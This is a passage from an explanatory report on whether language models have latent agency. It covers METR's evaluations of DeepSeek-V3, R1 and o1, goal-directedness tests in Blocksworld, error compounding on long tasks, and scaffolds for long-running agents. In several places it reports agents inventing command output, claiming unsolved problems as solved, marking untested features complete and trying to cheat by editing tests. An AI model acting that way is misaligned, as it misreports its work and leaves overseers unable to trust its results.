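Davidson and colleagues recommended treating a model's measured abilities as a lower bound and imposing protective measures before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. The size of this safety margin should depend on how fast the enhancements improve, and attempts to predict this have been unreliable.

Lifland and colleagues estimated that all enhancements together were adding about a factor of ten in CEG per year. They first guessed what each technique would be worth on an "average task". By their count, scaffolds had gone from a CEG of 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023. They then ranked the five categories of enhancement from largest to smallest and combined them as

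total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

with M = 0.6, so that each further category counts for less. Applied to the category totals in their table, this gives a combined gain of about 45,000, which is hard to believe of any real system. They chose M largely by intuition, and values from 0.3 to 0.8 change the annual factor from about 4 to about 40. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and ended up recommending that future work track raw performance and run experiments in place of CEG.

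Pimpale and colleagues predicted that models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. In their model, simple scaffolds reach 90% almost two years after the best ones. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the predicted gap was only 11 points, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. The size of an uplift therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into scaffolds for a benchmark, which makes it a poor measure of the model's latent abilities.

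They also warned that their forecast might be too cautious, because most of their data came from models made before reasoning training. Epoch AI later estimated the CEG of that training at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. In the Claude models it examined, roughly half of the gain came from the training itself and half from letting the model think for longer. The estimates are based on mathematics and science questions, where a model can achieve the whole gain without taking any actions.

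## Reasoning models placed in agent loops: o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a more direct test of latent agency possible when it released a chat model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It had built both on the same pretrained model, and neither seemed to have had much practice at acting as an agent. R1 was far better than V3 at programming contests. If a capacity for autonomous action comes with problem-solving ability, R1 should have been a far better agent too.

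DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight, so METR could test them without DeepSeek's involvement. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview (September 2024) and o1 (January 2025), followed by V3 (February 2025) and R1 (March 2025).

### How Triframe chooses an action

METR started with Modular, its basic scaffold, which had worked well for most leading models. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, Modular was not enough to get good performance out of V3, so the testers switched to Triframe, which chooses each command in four steps:

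1. The model writes a plan.
2. The model writes three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, for the sake of variety.
3. The model rates each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. Triframe averages the two ratings, runs the command with the highest average and adds the result to the record.

Suppose an agent is repairing the failing test from the earlier example, and its first edit hasn't worked. A command that runs the tests again might get ratings of 0 and −1, averaging −0.5. A command that displays the test file might get 2 and 1, averaging 1.5. If no other command has a higher average, Triframe displays the test file. A model that keeps repeating a failed approach can break out of it this way, provided that at least one of its six proposals is new and the model rates that proposal highest.

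METR's most elaborate GPT-4 agent also chose among several proposed actions, but a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned for the purpose rated them. In Triframe, the model under test does the rating. The clerk from the earlier thought experiment could run Triframe with a one-page manual that said nothing about any particular task, so premise 3 nearly holds. It doesn't hold completely, because the loop makes the model plan and compare alternatives before every action, which it might never do unprompted.

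METR reports that the switch significantly improved V3's performance but gives no score for V3 in Modular, so the size of the uplift is unknown. METR later used Triframe with stronger models, including GPT-5.

### Better at contests, hardly better as an agent

To METR, V3 seemed to have had no training as an agent and to tend to act as a chatbot. It sometimes repeated the same failing action a great many times, which reminded the testers of a raw pretrained model. It invented output for commands that had returned none, and it claimed to have solved problems when it had no solution. It also made simple arithmetic mistakes, such as when comparing two decimal numbers, and so misread the logs that showed its own scores. However, METR inferred V3's training from its behaviour, and DeepSeek offered a function-calling interface for V3, which suggests the model had at least some practice at writing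 single tool calls.

R1 did not support function calls when METR tested it, so METR told it to write its commands inside marked code blocks. If a reply contained several blocks, the scaffold ran the first one and discarded everything after it. The scaffold also removed R1's chain of thought from the record before the next call, to save space. These changes improved R1's results on practice tasks.

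DeepSeek had reported that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two sets of contest-style programming problems. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* found almost none of this lead on 76 tasks in cybersecurity, AI research, software engineering and self-replication. R1 had a 50% time horizon of slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 for V3. A month earlier, METR had measured about 30 minutes for V3 on a slightly larger set of tasks, so a small change in the tasks changed the result about as much as R1's reasoning training did. R1 could also use up to 8 million tokens per run, while V3 could use 2 million.

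The result was similar on *RE-Bench*, in which Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven problems in machine-learning research. Each problem comes with a starting solution, powerful processors and a way to check the score. METR used six of the problems, with a scaffold called AIDE that had done better than Triframe in early trials. R1 did only slightly better than V3, and it needed 16 hours per problem to do about as well as o1 did in one hour.

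METR lists several faults that kept recurring in R1's runs:

- It called a tool in its chain of thought and then made up the result, although the scaffold had run nothing.
- It returned no command, or several at once, when the prompt asked for exactly one.
- It could not repair its own code over multiple attempts. METR thought it might have done better by starting over.
- It second-guessed itself at length and repeated work, and it could not shorten its thinking even when a message told it that its token budget was nearly gone.

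When R1 understood a problem correctly, it could sometimes write a medium-length program that worked the first time, but it did poorly after a first attempt failed.

Training on reasoning without tools may explain the invented results. A model that cannot run a program can at best work out in its chain of thought what the program would print, and training reinforces this when it leads to a correct final answer. The same habit is a fault in an agent loop, where the real output is available and may be different.

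### The measurements of June 2025

METR measured the DeepSeek models again in June 2025 and published the results alongside those of earlier models. The 50% column gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Reasoning model | Scaffold | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Modular | 9 (4–18) | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Triframe | 18 (9–35) | 3.9 |
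| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | No | Modular | 29 (13–58) | 4.6 |
| o1-preview | Yes | Duet | 22 (11–40) | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Triframe | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 |
| o1 | Yes | Flock | 39 (18–82) | 6.0 |

V3's drop from 33 minutes to 18 doesn't mean it got worse. The new figures come from different tasks, including a set of much shorter ones, and the testers used different sampling settings and spent only about one workday on each model. They also scored a run zero if the agent tried to cheat, for example by editing the tests. Changing the tasks can shift any model's horizon, so only comparisons within one set of measurements are safe. When METR updated its suite again in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*).

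In the June set, R1's 50% horizon is 27 minutes, about one and a half times V3's 18 minutes and a bigger lead than in March. The intervals overlap widely, but this alone doesn't show that the models are equal, because both faced the same tasks and share some of the uncertainty. At 80% reliability the lead nearly vanishes, with R1 at 4.3 minutes and V3 at 3.9. An updated R1 from May 2025 had a 50% horizon of 31 minutes, longer than the original's, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than V3's. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI agents than two-minute ones, which also suggests that the step from 18 to 27 minutes reflects a small gain in ability. R1 used about eight times as much working time as V3 and cost about four times as much.

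OpenAI's models show a much larger gap. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, though it could not set a confident upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities. Even so, in the June data, o1-preview's horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-4o's, and o1's is more than four times as long as GPT-4o's. METR labels its o1 agent "elicited", meaning that the testers had worked to improve its performance.

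This could mean that reasoning ability does turn into agency when the scaffold suits the model. But OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so premise 1 is impossible to check. The data also contain no run of GPT-4o in o1's scaffold. The jump from 9 minutes to 39 therefore combines the effects of reasoning training, any agent training OpenAI may have added, and the scaffold. V3 and R1 are better matched, and the gap between them is small.

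Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)'s results fit poorly with the expectation that agency follows from reasoning. The model wrote no long chains of thought and ran in the basic scaffold, yet it did much better than R1 in March and about as well in June.

### Did R1's competence fail to convert?

These results may mean that R1 had the competence but could not use it in an agent loop. The faults METR describes fit this reading well, since a model that makes up its results and can't recover from an error will waste much of its skill. In the twenty-step example from the first section, raising accuracy at each step from 95% to 97% raises the chance of finishing all twenty steps from 36% to 54%. So if R1's contest results had carried over to the individual steps of METR's tasks, its horizon should have grown noticeably, unless new faults cancelled the gain.

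The rival reading is that METR's testers had not tried hard enough. They spent less than a week adapting the scaffold to R1 and saw noticeable improvement on the practice tasks in that time, so another month might have brought more. Some of R1's faults are easy targets, and METR's rule of running only the first block already dealt with some of the replies that contained several commands. No scaffold can as easily supply the judgement that a line of attack has failed. METR itself expected more from training than from scaffolding, and speculated that basic training for agency could significantly improve both models. (The V3 report is inconsistent here, as its opening guesses that more elicitation, including such training, would not change the results much.)

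Another possible explanation is that R1 had little extra competence of the relevant kind. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, and 3 points higher on Aider-Polyglot, another programming benchmark. Contest problems are short and state everything the solver needs to know, whereas METR's tasks are closer to ordinary engineering. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring a model's skill at the parts of a task as well as its success on the whole, as the goal-directedness tests of Everitt and colleagues do.

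The absolute scores are better evidence for latent agency than the comparison. V3 and R1 had little or no known agent training, and their scaffold contained no knowledge of the tasks, yet V3's horizon was twice GPT-4o's and R1's was three times GPT-4o's. The pretrained GPT-4 in METR's earlier experiment had completed 5% of its tasks. So V3 and R1 had a fair amount of agency that a general-purpose scaffold could bring out. However, the DeepSeek results count against the idea that stronger reasoning automatically brings more latent agency.

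### Seventy-eight examples, on top of a great many others

If METR was right about training, a small amount of it might close the gap. The *LIMI* experiment from the first section looks like support, since 78 examples greatly improved GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench. But its starting model was nothing like R1. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes agent training at every stage after pretraining:

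- A middle stage included large numbers of synthetic records of agents at work.
- The supervised examples that followed, millions in all, included tool use and whole software projects.
- Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for finding correct answers on the web and for code that passed tests.
- A further round rewarded it for completing tasks that took many function calls.

GLM-4.5 solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified before it was fine-tuned on the 78 examples. The fine-tuning adjusted a model that was already trained as an agent, so it is weak evidence of how much training a pure reasoning model would need to become an agent.

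The rest of the experiment also suggests a narrow effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same model on other collections of agent records, two of them lowered its AgencyBench score from 45.1%, one to 29.2% after 260 examples and the other to 36.7% after 7,610. The paper reports that the 78 examples raised a broader average from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that average includes AgencyBench. The average of the seven other scores rose from about 42% to 46%.

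The command-line scaffold also lowered those seven scores on average. Xiao and colleagues ran the same benchmarks with and without it, and GLM-4.5 averaged 42% with the scaffold and 49% without. The fine-tuned model lost less, averaging about 46% with it and 50% without. One plausible explanation is that training on the 78 examples, which people had recorded in this scaffold, taught the model to use it better.

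Newer experiments confirm that small sets of long examples can greatly affect models that are already capable. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, on 239 records of connected software changes, with an average of 116 tool calls each, raised its score on the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon by 47% in relative terms. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B on records from 1,500 task environments, and its results improved on all 12 benchmarks they tried.

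The length of the examples matters as well as their number. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) finds that agents trained on short records give up too early, while agents trained on very long ones keep acting after they need to. Records of intermediate length produce useful persistence. Training on all the short records and then on a well-chosen half of the long ones produced more reliable agents than using every long record. This suggests that models learn persistence partly from their examples. A model may be able to continue a task without having a consistent tendency about when to stop.

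### Reasoning followed by agent training

METR's experiments did not compare versions of V3 and R1 that had received the same agent training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, reports a close equivalent. Yandex saved copies of its model before and after a final stage of pretraining on reasoning data. It then gave both copies the same "cold start", a first round of supervised fine-tuning, and tested them as agents.

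| Benchmark (one attempt) | Without reasoning stage | With reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| Tau2 | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| BFCL, function calls | 67.8% | 69.2% |

This time, reasoning did improve agentic performance. The gain of 23 points on SWE-bench Verified is more than three times R1's lead over V3. The gain is smallest on BFCL, where the main difficulty is writing the function calls themselves. An appealing interpretation is that reasoning ability and agent training complement each other, so that better reasoning adds little agency until a model has also been trained to act in a loop.

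Before the cold start, the reasoning stage had raised the model's score on Codeforces problems from 23.3% to 68.9% with eight attempts per problem. After the cold start, its advantage with a single attempt was only 6.6 points on Codeforces and 3.8 on a mathematics competition. So the stage helped much more with repairing real software than with contest problems, where one would expect it to help most. If its data included records of tool use or repository work, part of the gain came from what was in effect agent training. The stage also differs from R1's training because the model learned to predict written reasoning and was not rewarded for correct answers.

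*Kimi-Dev* (2025) supports the complementary view. Its developers first trained a model in a fixed workflow, with separate steps for finding a bug and repairing it. The model still needed further training to work in SWE-agent, a scaffold in which it had to choose its own actions, but the skills it had already learned made that training more efficient.

### Current models no longer fit the test

Few leading reasoning models are now trained the way R1 was. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report that frontier models now go through "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For coding models, this stage uses hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent records. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using significantly more agent and coding examples than GLM-4.5, followed by separate reinforcement learning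 for reasoning and for agent tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes generating more than a million task instances and running an agent on each to produce midtraining data.

The short version of NVIDIA's agent fine-tuning uses 33 billion tokens, about ten thousand times as many as *LIMI*'s 78 examples contain, and the full version uses 100 billion. Returns diminish as training grows, but even the early gains come from a large amount of it. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) found that agent performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of midtraining tokens, with a significant improvement in the first 34 billion of 340 billion.

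The time horizons of current models therefore can't show whether agency was latent, even though Claude Opus 4.5's is more than ten times R1's figure of June 2025. The two figures come from different task suites.

One of NVIDIA's experiments bears on whether agent training brings out an ability or teaches a new one. Singhal and colleagues midtrained a model on 100 billion tokens, once with agent records in the mixture and once without, and gave both versions the same full fine-tuning. Teaching the model to solve new problems should raise the share it solves in at least one of three attempts, while making it more dependable should mainly raise its success on a single attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, single-attempt success rose from 60.5% to 63.5% with the records, and three-attempt success rose only from 72.6% to 73.2%. On a version of the benchmark with more programming languages, the gains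 were 2.5 and 1.3 points.

Those figures suggest that the agent records mainly made the model more dependable, rather than giving it new abilities. Results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, suggest the opposite, because the agent records raised success within eight attempts by 9 points, more than they raised single-attempt success. But these results were noisy, and with eight attempts the same model did slightly better without any midtraining.

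## Blocksworld and long-task tests: competence, goal-directedness and persistence measured apart

R1's results left open whether a model lacks a skill or fails to use it. Everitt and colleagues addressed this with goal-directedness tests published in April 2025. They measured how well a model did each part of a task separately, calculated from those results how well it should do on the whole task, and compared this with its actual performance.

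### The goal-directedness formula

Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average score on the whole task, R₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R\* is the average score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the model did no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the testers underestimated the model's abilities.

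Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average. If full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm, then

GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67

The tallest pair might actually measure 18.5 cm, but the model isn't penalised for falling half a centimetre short, because R\* depends on what this model can do.

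The difficult part is estimating R\*. Everitt and colleagues used Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model measures, picks up and stacks by writing commands. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error. In a separate test, the researchers recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times. Each time, their program added errors from this record to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. The average of these heights is R\*, the result to expect from a model that measures as carefully in the full task as in the single-block test.

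In one of the three other tasks, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower was as tall as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The hardest task combined measuring, planning and building. For these tasks, the researchers also separately tested how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it compared them, and how reliably it could build a given one.

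### Models that measured too little

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 random seeds for each task. Most models were not fully goal-directed, which would have meant a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance.

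Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain performance. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on this larger task, but only about as many as expected from their separate tests, so their goal-directedness was high. The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure reflects something general about each model.

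Models often do worse as their input gets longer, which could have explained the results. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception. This check is also a small scaffold experiment. A program that hands out the steps in order can raise a model's score without improving its ability to measure or stack, because it ensures that the model finishes each part properly before starting the next.

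Prompts had a weaker effect. Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its results stayed far below R\*, so a prompt alone, which is the test for latent agency in the strongest sense, brought out only part of the unused ability.

A model can also score a GD of 1 without making a full effort. In the paper's sample runs, models that only had to estimate one height stopped after three to five measurements, though the instructions set no limit. Five measurements leave a typical error of about 4.5%, and a hundred would reduce it to 1%. If a model also makes little effort in the separate tests, R\* comes out too low and GD too high. The researchers also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from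 smaller models, so the scores may omit some of those models' worst failures.

The results don't include reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often invented the environment's replies, as R1 did in METR's tests, which made systematic testing difficult. The method therefore can't yet explain why R1 did poorly.

### Mistaken beliefs or a neglected goal

A model may also pursue its goal consistently but have a wrong picture of its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a picture inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a complete text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. It made the optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

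Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The decoded maps were about 70% accurate, and on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures come from the model's imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

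The true share may be lower. Only four moves are possible, and sometimes two of them are equally good, so some wrong moves would fit even a useless map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%). When the researchers altered the activations, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore haven't established that the decoded map causes the moves.

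Arghal and colleagues found a clearer lapse in a simpler experiment in the same paper. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The distraction did little harm here, since the model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it was plainly not caused by a lack of skill.

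### Giving up after a setback

Everitt and colleagues used a falling-tower test to measure whether a model keeps going when something goes wrong, which none of these scores measures. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a certain height. The model then receives a message that wind caused the collapse and that it can either stop or start over.

In one run, a version of GPT-4 Turbo stopped after its tower collapsed early on. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, wrote that it was "determined to complete this task", and then stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that built higher towers on average also had higher goal-directedness scores.

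This is a mild test of persistence. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell only once, and rebuilding it took about 30 actions. The message also presents stopping as perfectly acceptable, so a model may stop because it has learned to treat such offers as sincere.

How many times a model measures a single block is another possible sign of persistence, since each extra measurement helps less than the one before. But a simple count can't separate careful measuring from getting stuck. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measurement command, and an AutoGPT agent stuck on one subtask would also have scored well.

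### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

A model that never gives up can still fail a long task through uncorrected errors, as in the twenty-step example from the first section. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If *p* is the accuracy per step, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

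A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change the score on a single-step test, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), which derives this formula, also tests how well models carry out a long plan when the prompt supplies the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

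All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

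Accuracy at each step fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the record with correct ones or deliberately wrong ones. With a fully correct record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next, and making the model larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text consistently, so a record of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

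Reasoning training removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a clean one. Deleting earlier turns reduced the problem in models without such training, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it. So a scaffold that deletes earlier turns can give some of the same protection as reasoning training.

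Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Much of R1's advantage comes from writing out the intermediate sums, and this also greatly helped models without reasoning training when the prompt allowed it.

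The contrast with METR's results is still striking, because R1's time horizon was only about one and a half times V3's. R1 could evidently carry a long calculation through to the end, but keeping a running total does not require reacting to outside events or changing approach after a failure, both of which R1 did badly in an agent loop. Any scaffold with a Python tool could also do the whole sum with one short program, so this sort of endurance matters less to an agent than one might think from the numbers.

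### Is the failure rate constant?

The same arithmetic may explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. If *h* is its 50% horizon, then its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

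P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life: an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts the horizon at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

In Ord's interpretation, a constant rate would mean that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part ruins the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Such agents would have almost no persistence through errors.

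The data METR published in June 2025 allow a rough test. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and compares the measured 80% horizon with the one Ord's model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, predicted | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 (4–18) | 1.7 (0.7–3.8) | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 (14–51) | 4.3 (1.7–10) | 8.7 | 0.16 |
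| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 (28–89) | 15 (6–31) | 17 | 0.28 |
| o3 | 92 (46–169) | 20 (7–46) | 30 | 0.22 |

For o3, the predicted 30 minutes lies well within the interval of 7 to 46. The same is true of all 22 models in the data, so no single model's results refute the constant rate. But all 22 ratios, which range from 0.12 to 0.29, are below the predicted 0.32. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons to be roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The models faced largely the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent, but such a consistent shortfall needs an explanation.

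Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR fits its curve. METR (2026) explains that a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting these failures makes the curve too flat, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also lowered 80% horizons in the earlier data.

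The rest may reflect a failure rate that really does change. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, which medical researchers often use to study survival. One can write it as

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. With κ between 0.6 and 0.9, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 to 0.28 times the 50% horizon, a range that includes most of METR's published ratios.

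This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), though it remains a useful first approximation. The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, but the two disagree greatly at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull model puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

A failure rate that falls with task length may reflect differences between tasks rather than agents' persistence in recovering from early mistakes. Hamilton attributes it partly to persistence and suggests that humans are better at correcting errors. But these analyses compare success on different tasks of different lengths, and none followed agents through a task to record when they failed. If an agent can do some tasks reliably and others not at all, the average failure rate will appear to fall with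 length even if the agent never corrects anything. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, since the model either always or never completed most tasks of around two hours. Ord made a similar point about the human data, which mix people of different ability.

Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and its κ. More capable models fail less at every task length, but the way their success declines with length has not become more like the human pattern. This result is tentative because there are so few long tasks. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

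### Persistence supplied by code

Developers already use scaffolds to compensate for models' limited persistence. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes one for software projects that take hours or days, much longer than a model can work before its context is full. It compares the problem to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. According to a third-party summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents without help tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a change. In later sessions, agents saw that some work existed and declared the project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

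Anthropic's solution uses a different prompt for the first session. In that session the model, as the "initializer agent", turns the user's request into a list of features, writes a script that starts the program, and sets up a progress file and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. It writes no product code. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the model, as the "coding agent", reads the progress file and the Git history, works on the next part, and updates the record for the next session.

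Each device in such a scaffold takes over something that a more persistent or goal-directed model might do without help:

| Device | What it does | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | Keeps every unfinished part of the goal in view | Goal-directedness |
| Saved notes and version history | Preserve decisions and work after the context is full | Persistence through lost context |
| Retry rule | Calls the model again after a failure or an early stop | Persistence after a setback |
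| Fresh session with a handover file | Removes old text, including old errors, and supplies a short account of the work | Persistence through errors and distractions |
| Automated tests | Decide whether a part is really finished | Competence at checking work |

The experiments in this section include simple versions of several of these scaffolding features. Leading a model through the parts of a Blocksworld task works like a to-do list, and deleting the wrong sums from the record works like starting a fresh session. A retry rule would have made the falling-tower test trivial, because a model that can stack 15 blocks would start again automatically after every collapse.

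Reliable tests and repeated attempts can together stop errors from compounding. Suppose a project has 200 features and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruined the project, its chance of success would be less than one in 20,000. If reliable tests catch each failure and the scaffold allows three independent attempts per feature, the chance rises to about 98%. The model is no better at writing features, but the scaffold has split one long task into 200 short ones, so a mistake uses up one attempt instead of ruining the project.

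Whether this persistence counts as the model's depends on which device is meant. A person who needs a to-do list is no less persistent for it, and the same could be said of a model that writes notes for its own later use. *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes a Claude agent playing Pokémon that kept accurate tallies over thousands of steps by writing them down. But a person also decides to make the list and remembers to check it. In Anthropic's scaffold, the model writes the list and the notes because it is prompted to, and it reads them because a script starts a new session and prompts it to do so.

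Removing the instructions is one way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. If a model with only a file system and a bare loop starts keeping notes and consults them after an interruption, the note-keeping is the model's contribution, even though the storage is not. A loop that restarts the model regardless of what it writes is always the scaffold's contribution. Success in Anthropic's full scaffold therefore does not satisfy premise 3 of the argument for latent agency. Success that continued without the retry rule and the fixed list would be much better evidence.

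The division also shifts as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says scaffolds contain assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and that these may become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added fresh sessions. The problem had largely disappeared by Claude Opus 4.6.

For safety testers, whether persistence comes from the model or its scaffold may matter less than how much work it takes to add the scaffold. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that someone can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file for the task list. A model that gives up easily is therefore not much safer than one that doesn't, if it has the other abilities it needs and someone is willing to do that work.

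The script can't as easily supply a way to tell success from failure. Evolutionary searches such as FunSearch can work with a model that fails most of the time, because a program scores every attempt. A software agent often has to judge its own work, and if it marks a broken feature as passing, the loop moves on to the next feature.

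## Coding agents: from SWE-agent to Claude Code and Codex

Developers have put a lot of work into scaffolds for repairing software, and since 2023 have tested most of them on one family of benchmarks. Using the same benchmarks makes it possible to compare how much a scaffold added to GPT-4 with how much it adds to models trained to act as agents.

### A benchmark made from real bug reports

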